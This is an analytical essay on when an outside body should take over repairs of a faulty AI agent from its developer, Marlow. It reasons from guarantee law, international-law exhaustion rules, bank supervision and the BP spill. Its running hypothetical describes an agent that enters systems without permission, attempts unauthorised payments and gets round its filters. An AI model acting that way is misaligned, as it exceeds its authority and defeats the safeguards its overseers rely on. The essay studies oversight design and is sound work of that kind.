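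Many courts have held that an owner who fails to follow the steps strictly loses the whole bond, according to the National Law Review, which gives the example of a Massachusetts contractor whose claim concerned a window supplier. Some strictness is justified, because an owner who hires replacement builders, finishes the job and sends the bill two months later has denied the surety the chance to do the work more cheaply. But releasing the surety completely can be far out of proportion to the harm. The 2010 form softened the rule for the first notice. If the owner fails to give it, the surety is released only to the extent that it can show actual prejudice. Veal (2023), in *AIA A312 Performance Bond*, calls this the one major shift of risk from the 1984 version.

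Proportion would matter even more in an AI rescue, because those who lose protection may not be those who made the mistake. Only the owner and its successors can enforce the construction bond. But if the Standby Office was released from its promise because a hospital sent its notice to the wrong address, patients and suppliers who had no part in the procedure would suffer.

### Remedies in the courts of the responsible state

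International law has a similar rule about trying the responsible party first. If a government seizes a foreign company's mine, the company's home state may take up the case, which lawyers call diplomatic protection, but generally only after the company has exhausted the remedies available in the country that seized the mine. In 2006 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body that drafts and codifies international law, set out this local-remedies rule in articles 14 and 15 of its draft articles on diplomatic protection.

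The rule gives the responsible state a chance to correct the wrong within its own legal system. The jurist Jiménez de Aréchaga, quoted in a United Nations report on the subject, based the rule on respect for that state's sovereignty and jurisdiction. A developer is not sovereign, but the practical argument still applies because Marlow controls the model and can repair it internally.

The company has to pursue its case as far as the local system allows. If it has no right of appeal to the highest court but can ask for permission to appeal, it has to ask. It must also use administrative procedures that can produce a binding decision. It does not have to ask for favours, such as clemency or an official's discretionary help. By the same reasoning, hospitals might have to use a formal repair procedure whose outcome bound Marlow, but they would not have to wait for a manager who had only offered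 to look into the problem.

Article 15 contains five exceptions. The futility exception took the most careful drafting, and the commission considered three versions:

- The remedies are obviously futile. The commission thought this too hard for the injured person to prove.
- The remedies offer no reasonable prospect of success. This it thought too generous to the injured person.
- The remedies provide no reasonable possibility of effective redress. The commission adopted this version and added cases in which no such remedy is reasonably available.

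The last two differ when a company will probably lose its appeal. It has little prospect of success, yet the courts may still be able to give effective redress to anyone with a good case. The tribunal therefore assumes that the company's claim is sound and examines whether the local system is reasonably capable of providing relief. The exception applies if the local courts have no jurisdiction, notoriously lack independence or have a settled line of decisions against such claims, but not merely because costs are high or the odds are poor.

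The corresponding inquiry for a developer would assume that the fault is real and examine whether the company has the people, access and authority to repair it. Marlow can retrain its model, so it would pass in March. A company that sold a similar agent but licensed the underlying model from someone else, without the right to alter it, might fail before attempting any repair. But an AI developer can have full access to its model and still not know how to remove a behaviour. Courts rarely face this difficulty, because a judge with the power to order compensation also knows how to order it.

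The rule has other exceptions. The company need not wait if the responsible state causes undue delay. The commission set no time limit for this, because what is reasonable depends on the circumstances, above all the amount of work a case involves. The company also need not continue if something manifestly prevents it from using the local courts, such as threats to its staff's safety. Finally, the responsible state can waive the rule, since it exists for that state's benefit.

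The waiver would be more complicated for Marlow, because the exhaustion condition also protects the Standby Office. If Marlow alone could waive it, Marlow could call in engineers at no charge whenever it liked. Each party should be able to waive only its own protection, so Marlow might let the office step in early if it also agreed to pay the full charge.

The remaining exception covers people who had no relevant connection with the responsible state when it injured them. The commission's example is the 1986 explosion at Chernobyl, which caused radioactive fallout as far away as Japan and Scandinavia. A person who invests in a foreign country arguably accepts its courts along with its other risks, but a Swedish farmer affected by the fallout had not accepted Soviet courts. The commission acknowledged that neither court decisions nor state practice clearly settled the point. Even so, its reasoning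 suggests that different victims of the same AI agent should face different conditions for getting outside help. Hospitals that bought Marlow's agent can fairly be expected to give Marlow the first chance to remedy the harm. A company whose system the agent broke into never chose to deal with Marlow, so it has a stronger claim to immediate help.

The commission's 2006 work on hazardous industrial activities, reproduced in a United Nations yearbook, similarly separates protection from repair. A plant's operator is mainly responsible for responding to an accident, and the state steps in if the operator cannot. But public authorities commonly evacuate people at once. Applied to Marlow, this would mean immediately blocking the agent's access to the most dangerous systems, while Marlow still had time to find the cause.

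### Unwilling, unable or manifestly failing

In the bakery and mining cases, the party with the complaint is the one who must exhaust the remedies. The bank can sue quickly if it wants its money sooner, and the mining company can file its appeal the next day. The hospitals, however, cannot hurry Marlow's engineers. The International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and similar offences, faces this harder problem because it has to judge someone else's efforts.

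Under *Rome Statute Art. 17*, part of the court's founding treaty, the court must leave a case alone if a state with jurisdiction is investigating or prosecuting it, unless the state is "unwilling or unable genuinely" to do so. The same protection applies if the state has investigated and decided not to prosecute. According to a summary from VU Amsterdam, the judges first establish whether the state has investigated the case or is doing so, and only then consider whether it is willing and able. A state that does nothing gets no protection, however good its courts are. Similarly, Marlow could not keep the Standby Office away by pointing to its excellent engineers if none of them were working on the problem.

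Under the treaty, a state is unwilling if it holds proceedings to shield the suspect, delays without justification, or uses investigators who are not independent, in a way that is inconsistent with an intention to bring the person to justice. A state is unable if the collapse or unavailability of its legal system prevents it from obtaining the suspect or the evidence, or from otherwise carrying out its proceedings. In 2013 judges found Libya unable to try Saif al-Islam Gaddafi, a son of its former ruler, because a militia was holding him outside the government's control. They therefore did not need to rule on whether Libya was willing. An outside party will often prefer to show that a developer lacks the means to fix a fault, since it can do so without accusing anyone of bad faith.

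The most important word in this test is "genuinely", which describes the effort rather than the outcome. That suits criminal justice, because an honest trial may properly end in an acquittal. It suits repairs less well, because Marlow's engineers might be entirely sincere and still fail month after month, and a test of sincerity alone would keep the Standby Office out as long as they kept trying. States can hold the court off for years by keeping their own proceedings moving, as Colombia did.

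The responsibility to protect, a principle governments adopted after the atrocities of the 1990s in Rwanda and the Balkans, began with similar words. The United Nations' *About the Responsibility to Protect* traces it to a commission that Canada set up. The commission gave other states a residual responsibility when a government was clearly unwilling or unable to protect its people, or was itself committing the crimes. Governments chose a different test at the 2005 World Summit. In paragraph 139 of the summit's outcome document, which the UN page quotes, they said they were prepared to take collective action if peaceful means were inadequate and national authorities were "manifestly failing" to protect their populations.

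A test of manifest failure depends on what is happening to people rather than on the government's motives or abilities. It therefore suits a misbehaving AI agent better than a test of sincerity. In June, Marlow's agent is still attempting unauthorised payments, and an observer can establish this without knowing why Marlow's fixes failed. But failure is manifest only if people can see it. Journalists and refugees can report a massacre, whereas an agent's unauthorised actions may appear only in Marlow's own logs.

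The promise in paragraph 139 is also weak. Governments said they were prepared to act case by case through the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a decision. Nobody has to respond when a state manifestly fails. A clear test of failure helps little if the body that applies it can then do nothing.

### Walzer's objection to "last resort"

Just war theory traditionally requires that war be a last resort. The political philosopher Michael Walzer objected, in a preface to *Just and Unjust Wars* written after the 1991 Gulf War, that nobody ever reaches a last resort, because it is always possible to try something else first or to do the same thing again. Before that war, governments could have sent another envoy, or given sanctions another six months and then extended them again. Taken literally, the condition rules out every war, including wars of self-defence against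 an aggressor who is still willing to talk.

This objection applies even more to software than to diplomacy, because another attempt is so easy to make. Marlow already has a fourth fix available and will have a fifth after that.

The best-known reply is *The Responsibility to Protect* (IDRC, 2001), the report of a Canadian-sponsored commission. The report keeps last resort as a condition for military intervention but does not require that every alternative has literally been tried, since there is often no time. An untried remedy can count as exhausted if there are reasonable grounds for believing it would not have succeeded.

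This answers Walzer's objection, but it replaces a question about the past with a prediction, and people's predictions tend to follow their interests. Marlow's engineers will believe their next fix will work, and a Standby Office that doesn't want to spend the money will readily agree. So "reasonable prospect" needs a more definite meaning.

The numbers from the earlier game, in millions of dollars, can supply one. A rescue costs 30. Suppose that one more fix has a probability *q* of working and that the public loses *d* while Marlow tries it. If the fix works, nobody has to pay for a rescue, so the attempt saves 30*q* on average. It is worth waiting for if

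30*q* > *d*.

If the public loses 3 during the attempt, a fix is worth trying when its chance of success is better than one in ten. If the public loses 15, the chance must be better than even. Once the loss reaches 30, even a fix that is certain to work is not worth waiting for. Whether a remedy is reasonable therefore depends on how much harm the agent does during the attempt. The commission on diplomatic protection left that harm out of its futility test. That omission is defensible when the delay mostly costs money that a court can later award with interest.

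The formula is only a rough guide. It assumes that the rescue will work and that Marlow and the office cannot work at the same time. It also leaves out how early help affects other developers' effort, although a well-chosen fixed charge would reduce that effect. Somebody still has to estimate *q*, and each failed fix is a reason to lower the estimate, particularly for another fix of the same kind.

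That last point deals with Walzer's second possibility, doing the same thing again. Before each attempt, Marlow could write down what it will do differently and what result it expects, such as fewer than two unauthorised actions a week for eight weeks. If it does not get that result, Marlow would have to explain why a similar attempt should turn out better. If it cannot, that type of remedy would count as exhausted, even though Marlow could keep repeating it.

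### Who decides, who proves and who waits

A test of whether a developer has exhausted its own remedies can favour the developer or the victims, depending on who applies it and who suffers while those remedies are being tried. Legal arrangements differ widely on both points.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Who has to show what | Who bears the loss meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee of collection | A court, if the parties disagree | The creditor shows that pursuing the debtor failed or would be useless | The creditor |
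| Benefit of discussion | A court | The guarantor points out assets to seize | The creditor, though in Québec the guarantor advances the costs |
| Guarantee of payment | A court, if the parties disagree | The creditor shows that the debt is due | The guarantor, once it has paid, until the debtor repays it |
| Demand guarantee | The guarantor, from documents alone | The beneficiary states the breach | The debtor, once it has reimbursed the guarantor |
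| Construction bond | The owner declares default; a court settles disputes | The owner shows it took the steps; the surety shows harm from a missing first notice | The owner, who can later recover delay costs |
| Local remedies | An international tribunal | The claimant shows that an exception applies | The injured person |
| International Criminal Court | The court's own judges | A state contesting a case shows that it is acting on it | The victims |
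| "Manifestly failing" | The Security Council | No rule | The population |

Marlow would be a poor judge of whether its own remedies are exhausted, because it may lose customers by admitting failure. The Standby Office has a reason to find that Marlow should try again, at least if the Office has to pay for the rescue. The hospitals have the opposite bias, since they lose little if help is called too soon. A biased decision-maker can be acceptable if it has very little to decide, as with a demand guarantee. The bank would rather not upset its customer by paying, but it can only check the papers, and it loses its right to object if it takes more than five days.

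An independent panel would have no such bias, but it would depend on Marlow for its information. Embedded evaluators like those at Anthropic could sign the kind of certificate a demand guarantee requires, but the certificate wouldn't be worth much unless they reported to somebody other than the developer.

When the evidence is unclear, as it often will be with AI systems, the burden of proof decides the case. The local-remedies rule places a heavy burden on the injured person who claims that a remedy would be useless. This is tolerable because that person can generally find out what the courts have done in similar cases. The same burden would be unfair to the hospitals, which cannot see Marlow's training records. A better model is the International Criminal Court's practice, which requires a state that wants the court to leave a case to it to give specific evidence of its own investigation,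 since the state holds the files. Marlow should likewise have to show that its next fix has a reasonable chance of working, and a failure to produce the logs should count against it.

Québec's code also has a milder rule, which requires the creditor to give the guarantor, on request, any useful information about the debt and how far the debtor has performed. If Marlow had a similar duty from the day the office made its promise, the office could follow the repairs as they happened instead of starting its investigation in June with three months of unfamiliar logs.

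Whoever bears the loss during a dispute has the strongest reason to end it. A state that has seized a mine keeps it while the company appeals, so the state has no reason to hurry. A company whose bank has paid on demand wants a quick hearing to get its money back. The construction bond has a useful middle position, because a surety that takes on the work owes the owner for the costs of delay, including delay from its own inaction, such as time spent on a dispute it loses.

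The Standby Office and Marlow could adopt a similar term. Whichever of them wanted to postpone the rescue would deposit a sum for each day of delay, and the money would go to the hospitals if the delay proved unjustified. That would discourage weak objections, but no deposit can compensate a patient who did not get a medicine in time. Where the dispute involves possible harm that money cannot repair, the agent should lose the relevant access until the dispute is settled, even though Marlow may turn out to be right.

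### Four rules applied to Marlow

The choice of rule changes the date on which the engineers arrive by several months.

| Rule | When help reaches the hospitals |
|---|---|
| Marlow must try every remedy | No predictable date |
| Marlow must try every reasonable remedy | June or early July |
| Marlow must try every remedy unless the claimant proves futility | Probably late summer |
| The office must help on demand | March |

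If Marlow must try every remedy before its remedies count as exhausted, they are not exhausted in June, because it can still combine its three fixes, retrain from an earlier version or try a method published the week before. The office owes nothing while Marlow has something left to try, so the hospitals get help only if Marlow gives up.

**Every reasonable remedy.** Suppose that in March the first fix has an even chance of working, and the public will lose 2 while Marlow tries it. The attempt saves 15 on average, which is more than the public loses, so the office should wait. In April, retraining has perhaps a one-in-three chance of working, and the public stands to lose 4 in the meantime. The average saving is 10, so the office should still wait. By June the agent is getting round its restrictions, and the public would lose 10 during a fourth attempt. Marlow can justify at most a one-in-five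 chance of success, so the average saving is only 6 and the office should step in. If the decision-maker already had the logs, help would arrive a few weeks after the third failure.

Under a **futility exception**, Marlow has to try everything unless the hospitals or the office can prove that Marlow is not reasonably capable of repairing the agent. In June they can show that three fixes have failed. Marlow can reply that it has the staff, the model and a new plan, and that poor odds do not amount to futility. The hospitals or the office would probably need an expert report on Marlow's records, which could take until August or September. The exception would work much faster against a developer that had gone bankrupt or had no right to change its model. Help could then come in March, before any repair was attempted.

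Under **payment on demand**, a hospital signs a statement in March that the agent has entered a system without permission, and the office has to respond within five business days. Help arrives before Marlow's filter has had time to work. Little is lost if that help is two engineers who read the logs and prepare the replacement, but if the hospitals move to the weaker model at once, the office has stepped in too early.

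That date would change if the hospital had to attach to its demand two certificates from an independent evaluator, each recording that the unauthorised actions had returned after Marlow declared a fix complete. The first would be available in April, when the actions got past the filter, and the second around the beginning of June, after the retraining stopped working. The office could then act within a week, without anyone having to predict whether a fourth fix would succeed. Marlow could still prevent the second certificate by never declaring the retraining complete.

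## How waiting becomes indefinite and what deadlines change

Marlow could delay the Standby Office's intervention by never declaring a repair complete. But a developer that reports every failure honestly can keep an outside party waiting just as long, and each month the outside party may seem to have a good reason to wait.

### One more month

Suppose a developer tries one remedy a month. Each month the public loses $5 million, and the outside party could end the harm at once for $30 million. By the earlier rule for judging one more fix, waiting another month is right only if 30*p* > 5, where *p* is the remedy's chance of working, so *p* must be greater than one in six.

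The outside party has to estimate that chance without knowing how capable the developer is. Suppose it thinks the developer is equally likely to be capable, with a 0.3 chance of success each month, or incapable, with a 0.05 chance. The average is 0.175, just above one in six, so the outside party should wait.

Then the first remedy fails. Capable developers fail 70 percent of the time and incapable ones 95 percent of the time, so the failure is some evidence that this developer is incapable. The probability that it is capable falls from 0.5 to

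(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.42,

and the chance that the next remedy works falls to about 0.156. Another month of waiting would now save 4.7 on average and cost 5, so the outside party should step in. It doesn't need to look more than a month ahead, because each further failure would lower the estimate again.

An outside party that gives every new remedy the same 0.175 chance of success, however many have already failed, will wait forever. At that chance, the developer would need just under six months on average, and the public would lose about 28.6 in that time, slightly less than the cost of a rescue, so waiting always looks better. This is an easy mistake to make, since engineers naturally describe a remedy by what is new about it. The reasoning would be correct if the remedies had nothing in common, but they all come from the same developer. A capable developer takes a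 little over three months on average, at a loss of about 17, while an incapable one takes twenty months, at a loss of 100. The average loss from waiting indefinitely is therefore about 58, twice what the outside party expected.

A deadline limits that loss even if nobody revises any probabilities along the way.

| When the outside party steps in | Expected cost to the public and outside party |
|---|---|
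| At once | 30.0 |
| After 1 failed month | 29.8 |
| After 3 failed months | 30.6 |
| After 6 failed months | 33.4 |
| After 12 failed months | 39.5 |
| Never | 58.3 |

Having a deadline matters much more than its exact date. Compared with the best possible deadline, a three-month deadline adds less than 1 to the cost, while having no deadline adds almost 29.

An outside party can also wait indefinitely without misjudging the odds. Suppose it pays the whole 30 from its own budget but counts only a fifth of the public's loss, or 1 a month. Waiting then looks worthwhile whenever *p* is above one in thirty. Even a developer known to be incapable has a chance of one in twenty, so the outside party keeps waiting every month. With these numbers, it will wait indefinitely for such a developer whenever it counts less than 30 percent of the public's loss. A deadline that somebody else enforces would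 help, but better information about the developer would not.

### Several possible rescuers

Marlow's customers might hope for help from a ministry, an insurer or a rival developer as well as from the Standby Office. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) models a group in which one volunteer is enough to provide something everyone wants. Each member would rather act than see nobody act, but would most like somebody else to do it.

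Suppose that a rescue is worth 100 to each party and costs 30 to whoever carries it out. A party that acts gains 70 for certain. A party that holds back gains 100 if at least one of the others acts and nothing otherwise. If all the parties are alike and cannot coordinate, they settle into a pattern in which acting and holding back are equally attractive, which requires a 0.3 chance that all the others hold back. With two parties, each therefore holds back with probability 0.3, and the chance that nobody acts is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 percent. With five, each holds back with probability 0.74, and the chance that nobody acts is about 22 percent. For *n* parties the chance is

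(30/100)^(*n*/(*n* − 1)),

which approaches 30 percent as the group grows.

Adding rescuers therefore makes rescue less likely, but only up to a point. *Let George Do It* quotes the economist Mancur Olson's harsher 1965 conclusion that larger groups are less likely to obtain even a minimal amount of a collective good. The result also assumes that one party does all the work. *The Volunteer’s Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025) assumes instead that the cost falls as more parties volunteer, and finds that a larger group may then be more likely to act if the cost is low enough. This version might fit several developers that lent Marlow engineers, but probably not several insurers each hoping that another would pay.

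Rescuers can often watch one another and postpone the decision. Weesie (1994) analysed how long they wait in *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma*. In a simple version where everyone knows the costs, a party will wait as long as the harm it suffers while waiting is no greater than the expected saving from somebody else going first. Suppose a rescue costs 30 units and delay causes 5 units of harm a month in total. If two funds share that harm equally, the average delay is six months. If five funds share it equally, the average delay is two years.

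Naming one party as the first to act removes most of the problem. Without a named party, the equilibrium for unequal players makes the party with the lower cost less likely to act. If acting costs one party 10 and the other 30, the first acts with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.9. *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game* (Diekmann, 1993) compared theory with experiments on such games. People did not behave as that equilibrium predicts. Theories in which players settle on an obvious candidate fitted better, although some players still left the job to others. The law can make one party the obvious candidate by requiring it to act first, by a set date.

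### Seventeen years in Colombia

The International Criminal Court's prosecutor opened a preliminary examination of Colombia in 2004. At this stage the prosecutor decides whether to investigate or leave the crimes to the country's own courts. The prosecutor closed the examination in October 2021 without opening an investigation.

There is a good case that this was deferral. Human Rights Watch (2021) describes more than fifty years of armed conflict in which soldiers, paramilitaries and guerrillas committed thousands of grave international crimes. The Special Jurisdiction for Peace, the tribunal the prosecutor endorsed most strongly, came out of a 2016 peace agreement, twelve years after the examination began. Colombia had no deadline for showing results, and any progress in its courts could justify waiting another year. An exception for undue delay, like the one in the local-remedies rule,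 is hard to use against a state that keeps taking some action.

On the other hand, the prospect of an international investigation may have pushed domestic trials forward in Colombia. The International Criminal Court reports that when the examination closed, its prosecutor, Karim Khan, found that three sets of Colombian courts were making progress and that the country was not inactive, unwilling or unable to act. *Transitional Justice* reports that some observers called this a success for "positive complementarity", the idea that the court should encourage national trials rather than replace them. Colombia also signed an agreement to keep protecting and funding its own institutions, according to the American Society of International Law. Khan warned that the court could reopen the examination if Colombia failed in its obligations (ICTJ's *ICC Closes Preliminary War Crimes Examination into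 Colombia After 17 Years* (2021) quotes reactions from governments and critics).

Critics of the closure unintentionally supported this view. José Miguel Vivanco of Human Rights Watch called the decision "premature, misinformed, and detrimental to justice" and feared that Colombia's special courts would become an easier target, according to ABS-CBN's *ICC closes preliminary war crimes examination into Colombia after 17 years*. That fear makes sense only if the open examination had been protecting the courts.

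So the waiting probably did some good, but nobody can observe what Colombia would have done with a shorter examination or none at all. The game suggests how much pressure would have to improve a developer's chances to justify an open-ended wait. If watching an incapable developer raised its monthly chance of success from 1 in 20 to 1 in 10, the outside party should still step in. To justify waiting, the chance would have to rise above 1 in 6, more than three times what it was. An outside party that says its presence is helping should be able to point to an improvement of roughly that size, and a series of dated targets would show whether there had been one.

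### A bet on lower interest rates

American supervisors had to make a similar decision about hundreds of savings and loan associations, or thrifts, in the 1980s. Thrifts took short-term deposits and used them to make long-term mortgage loans, mostly at fixed rates. When interest rates soared after 1979, thrifts had to pay depositors more, but their old mortgages earned the same. Many became insolvent, meaning they owed more than their assets were worth. A federal insurance fund had promised to repay depositors, so every insolvent thrift that stayed open could add to the fund's losses.

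Supervisors let many failing thrifts stay open, a policy called forbearance. DeGennaro and Thomson (1992), in *Capital Forbearance and Thrifts*, give three reasons. Supervisors hoped that lower interest rates would restore the thrifts to health. They also had political clients and interests of their own, while taxpayers stood to bear the loss. Finally, the insurance fund did not have enough money to close so many thrifts.

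The thrifts already had to hold a minimum amount of capital, roughly the owners' money available to absorb losses. Supervisors lowered the minimum from about 5 percent of assets to 4 percent in November 1980 and to 3 percent in January 1982. They also loosened the accounting rules, which let a thrift report more capital without having more money. After 1987, supervisors largely ignored the minimum.

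To find out whether waiting had saved money, DeGennaro and Thomson followed 952 thrifts that had missed the capital standard at the end of 1979. They estimated that dealing with all of them promptly in 1980 would have cost $8.36 billion, or $14.71 billion on the highest estimate. By July 1992 the government had directly closed 361 of them, at a cost of $20.34 billion in 1980 values. Taxpayers lost money even though interest rates fell, as supervisors had been waiting for them to do. The rate on three-month Treasury bills dropped from 16.3 percent in May 1981 to single digits by August 1982.

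The Congressional Budget Office's estimate was larger. It found in 1991 that failing to close thrifts as soon as they became insolvent had cost $66 billion, more than half of the $127 billion bill for 1,130 institutions (American Banker's *Eased Regulations Doubled Cost Of the Thrift Bailout, Study Says*). But the study covered only thrifts that eventually needed a costly resolution. It left out those that became insolvent and later recovered, so it may overstate the cost of waiting. DeGennaro and Thomson avoided this problem by starting with every thrift below the standard.

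Benston and Carhill argued in 1992 that many troubled thrifts had not taken excessive risks and that keeping them open until they recovered had been profitable for taxpayers. Kane and Yu (1994), in *How Much Did Capital Forbearance Add to the Tab*, used the same reports, from 1985 to 1989, to measure the cost directly. They found that delaying a closure by no more than a year would have gained money about as often as it lost money, before counting indirect damage such as the overbuilding of commercial property. Repeating the delay year after year was costly. This result resembles the monthly game, in which one delay is harmless but an unlimited series of them is ruinous.

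Kane and Yu also point out that when an insolvent thrift recovered, most of the benefit went to its private owners, and when it did not, the insurance fund paid. An outside party that waits for a developer to recover is in the same position if it bears the loss from failure and has no claim on what the developer earns by surviving.

### Closing banks by rule

Bank supervisors also waited to act. *Bank Supervision*, 1991 testimony from the GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 72 cases and found that regulators could and should have acted more strongly in 37. It proposed tripwires tied to specific unsafe practices.

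Congress passed a law that year requiring "prompt corrective action", but tied the compulsory steps mainly to capital. A bank whose capital falls below certain levels must submit a plan to restore it, and the restrictions tighten as capital falls further. Once a bank's tangible equity, a strict measure of the owners' money, falls to 2 percent of its assets, regulators generally have to close it within 90 days.

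The rule looked successful at the end of 1995, when almost no banks were short of capital (Benston and Kaufman, 1997), but the economy was growing and few banks were in trouble. Its first serious test was the financial crisis that began in 2007.

GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) examined 569 banks that fell below the capital thresholds between 2006 and September 2010. Of these, 270 failed, and each failure cost the deposit insurance fund money. The median loss was 27.7 percent of the bank's assets, compared with 29.1 percent for the 25 banks that failed without first falling below a threshold. After allowing for the banks' financial condition, GAO estimated that the rule lowered losses by 1 to 3 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance.

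In *Did the Financial Reforms of the Early 1990s Fail?*, Balla, Prescott and Walter (2015) found that losses at failed commercial banks were also higher after the law than before it, rising from about 14 percent of the banks' assets in 1986–92 to about 24 percent in 2007–13. Differences in the banks' balance sheets and in local economic conditions did not explain the rise. However, the rule and higher capital together probably reduced the number of failures.

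Supervisors had followed the rule. In the quarter before failure, the average bank had capital of about −1.5 percent of assets in the earlier crisis and +1.5 percent in the later one, so they were closing banks while some capital remained on the books. But a failed bank's assets typically sold for between 75 and 85 percent of their stated value, so a deadline based on the accounts came long after the capital was really gone. A bank with assets of 100 on its books and debts of 98 has just reached the 2 percent trigger, but if its assets will sell for 80, it is already 18 short of what it owes.

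*Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) finds evidence that earlier action reduces losses. Federal and state examiners take turns examining some American banks, and federal examiners tend to be stricter. Early in the crisis, it was nearly random which of them led a bank's examination, so the researchers could compare similar banks. Stricter supervision led to closure about a year sooner and cut the loss at failure by around 9 percent of assets, compared with an average loss of 23 percent. Part of the saving may come from strict examiners closing healthier banks, which are cheaper to close. Strictness also reduced lending, including types of loan with low default rates, and the paper concludes that some temporary forbearance can be the best policy in a crisis.

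Their study also makes the choice between rules and discretion less clear-cut. Supervisors generally closed banks on the basis of reported capital, but in the revised version, Correia and colleagues stress that examiners helped determine that figure by making troubled banks admit their losses. Corrections after examinations account for up to half of the fall in failing banks' capital over their last five years. A fixed threshold therefore works only if someone checks the number well. A rule for Marlow based on unauthorised payments per week would likewise depend on how thoroughly the logs are searched.

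### Late indicators, false alarms and managed numbers

Capital is a late indicator because a bank's loans go bad before it records the losses. GAO found in 2011 that bad loans, low liquidity and concentrated lending gave warning one to two years ahead. Of 252 failed banks that GAO reviewed, more than four in five had been on a supervisors' watch list, with a median of 631 days between listing and failure. Regulators had discretion to act during that time but used it inconsistently.

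Supervisors again delayed action before Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in March 2023, at an estimated cost to the insurance fund of $22.5 billion. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) reports that supervisors had identified numerous concerns at the two banks as early as 2018 but issued no enforcement actions. GAO asked Congress to add triggers based on factors other than capital, such as poor management or interest rate risk. Congress had not acted by February 2026.

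Completed unauthorised payments by an AI agent are like a bank's falling capital, because the harm has begun by the time they appear. Attempts blocked by a filter, or the agent's behaviour in tests, would give an earlier signal but also more false alarms. In the monthly game, 42 percent of the developers that fail in the first month are capable ones that would have succeeded fairly soon. Stepping in on a capable developer wastes about 13, because the rescue costs 30 and the public would have lost only 17 by waiting. Leaving an incapable developer alone for good wastes 70. With those numbers, an outside party should accept a good many false alarms, though fewer if a mistaken rescue would interrupt the work of several hundred hospitals. It can also tie mild steps to early signals and drastic steps to later ones, as the banking law does.

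A fixed trigger gives the developer a reason to influence the number that sets it off. Balla and colleagues found that banks with more interest recorded as earned but not yet collected were more likely to fail and caused larger losses. One explanation is that banks have some freedom to keep counting interest from borrowers who are unlikely to pay. Marlow could do something similar by classifying a payment as a test, or by giving the agent less work during the weeks that count. Using several measures and letting an outsider choose the weeks would both make this harder. Some discretion is still useful for failures that no measure anticipated, provided it can only be used to make help arrive sooner.

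The deadline is harder to manipulate if the clock starts with an event outside Marlow's control, such as a hospital's first report, and does not restart with each new repair. A ninety-day cure period starting in March would end in June, roughly when the case for stepping in became strong anyway. The office should be free to act sooner if the harm grows. But the record of bank supervision suggests that officials who are allowed to act early often don't, so the deadline can easily become the usual date for acting.

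### Extensions

If the outside party can extend a deadline for any plausible new remedy, it can again wait indefinitely. The thrift supervisors never had to announce an extension, because lowering the capital standard had the same effect. Mild wording can also allow indefinite waiting. In August 2023 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, told its examiners to "consider" escalating concerns that a bank had left uncorrected. GAO noted that under this guidance the examiners of Signature Bank would have had to consider escalation as early as 2019, but could still have decided against it.

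Refusing every extension would also be a mistake, because a developer sometimes finds the real cause of a fault the week before its deadline. In the monthly game, after one failure, the outside party should wait again only if it sees new evidence at least 1.2 times as likely to come from a capable developer as from an incapable one. The required ratio rises to about 2.2 after three failures and about 5.5 after six. Each extension should therefore be harder to get than the last, but in practice the first tends to serve as a precedent for the second.

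Suppose that in June, after three failed fixes, Marlow asks for another month and offers a successful laboratory test of the fourth fix as evidence. If capable developers always pass that test and incapable ones pass it half the time, a capable developer is only twice as likely to pass as an incapable one. With the game's numbers, that is not quite enough to justify waiting, and the engineers should leave for Marlow's offices.

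## What the outside party must have ready before it can help

The Standby Office can send its thirty engineers to Marlow in June only if it has already hired them. Once there, the engineers need passwords, permission to work on the agent, logs that go back to March, and a replacement system that hospitals can connect to. The calculations so far left all of this out, because they were based on a rescue that costs $30 million and always ends the harm.

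Suppose instead that a rescue works with probability *w*. The office then spends 30 to save the public 100*w* on average, so it has reason to act only if *w* is above 0.3. An office less ready than that would be right not to step in, even if its promise was sincere. Marlow would probably notice and keep up its own effort, as it does in the game when nobody will step in. The hospitals are in more danger, since they may have dropped their own backup arrangements because of the promise.

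Before it can help, an outside party needs information about the failure, legal and technical access, skilled people, equipment, and money it can spend at once. When the United States government had to respond to an oil spill in 2010, it had ample legal power but very little else on this list.

### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010 the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, and oil began to escape from BP's Macondo well, 5,000 feet below the surface. American law gave the federal government the power to direct the response, and a Coast Guard admiral had to approve each operation around the wellhead. But BP and its contractors had the ships, the underwater vehicles and most of the people who understood deepwater wells. *Stopping the Spill*, a draft staff paper from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, describes how the two sides worked together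 during the 87 days it took to stop the flow.

The Minerals Management Service, the only federal agency charged with understanding such wells, had at most five employees at the operation's base in Houston. One of them worked more than 80 hours a week and still missed over half of the BP engineering meetings he was supposed to attend. The agency checked BP's proposals for safety and compliance with its rules, but did not judge whether they would work or suggest alternatives. Two employees recalled senior officials asking them what they would do if the government took over. Both said they would hire a major oil company. Exxon, Shell and other competitors were already helping BP, so hiring one might not have changed much.

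Kenworthy and Johnson, writing for the Center for American Progress that May, urged the government to take command. But they also acknowledged that it lacked the equipment and expertise to replace BP, citing Admiral Thad Allen, who led the federal response.

BP's first attempts to stop the oil show why good records matter. Its engineers used underwater vehicles to try to close the blowout preventer, a stack of valves and cutting devices on top of the well. Transocean, the rig's owner, had not properly recorded a change it had made to the stack's plumbing. Nearly ten days passed before a Transocean representative realised that the engineers had been working on the wrong device. Meanwhile, oil and sand were wearing down the parts they needed to close. A government team working from the same records would presumably have made the same mistake.

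Next, BP tried to collect the oil by lowering a 98-ton dome over the larger leak. It told the Interior Department's leaders that the chance of success was "Medium/High". A BP executive later said the company's engineers had put the chance at 50 percent at best, and outside experts said the industry had widely expected failure. On 7 May, gas and cold seawater formed an icy slush that clogged the dome, which began to float towards the ships above. The government officially estimated at the time that 5,000 barrels of oil a day were escaping. It later put the flow in early May at about 60,000 barrels a day.

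The rule for judging one more fix is to compare its chance of success with the harm done during the attempt. Officials had not evaluated BP's estimate of the chance of success, and their own estimate of the harm was too low by a factor of twelve. Better estimates might not have changed the decision, because BP had no other device ready and the dome was unlikely to make the spill worse. But an outside party that has the power to decide can still decide wrongly under this rule if it lacks the expertise to judge the estimates.

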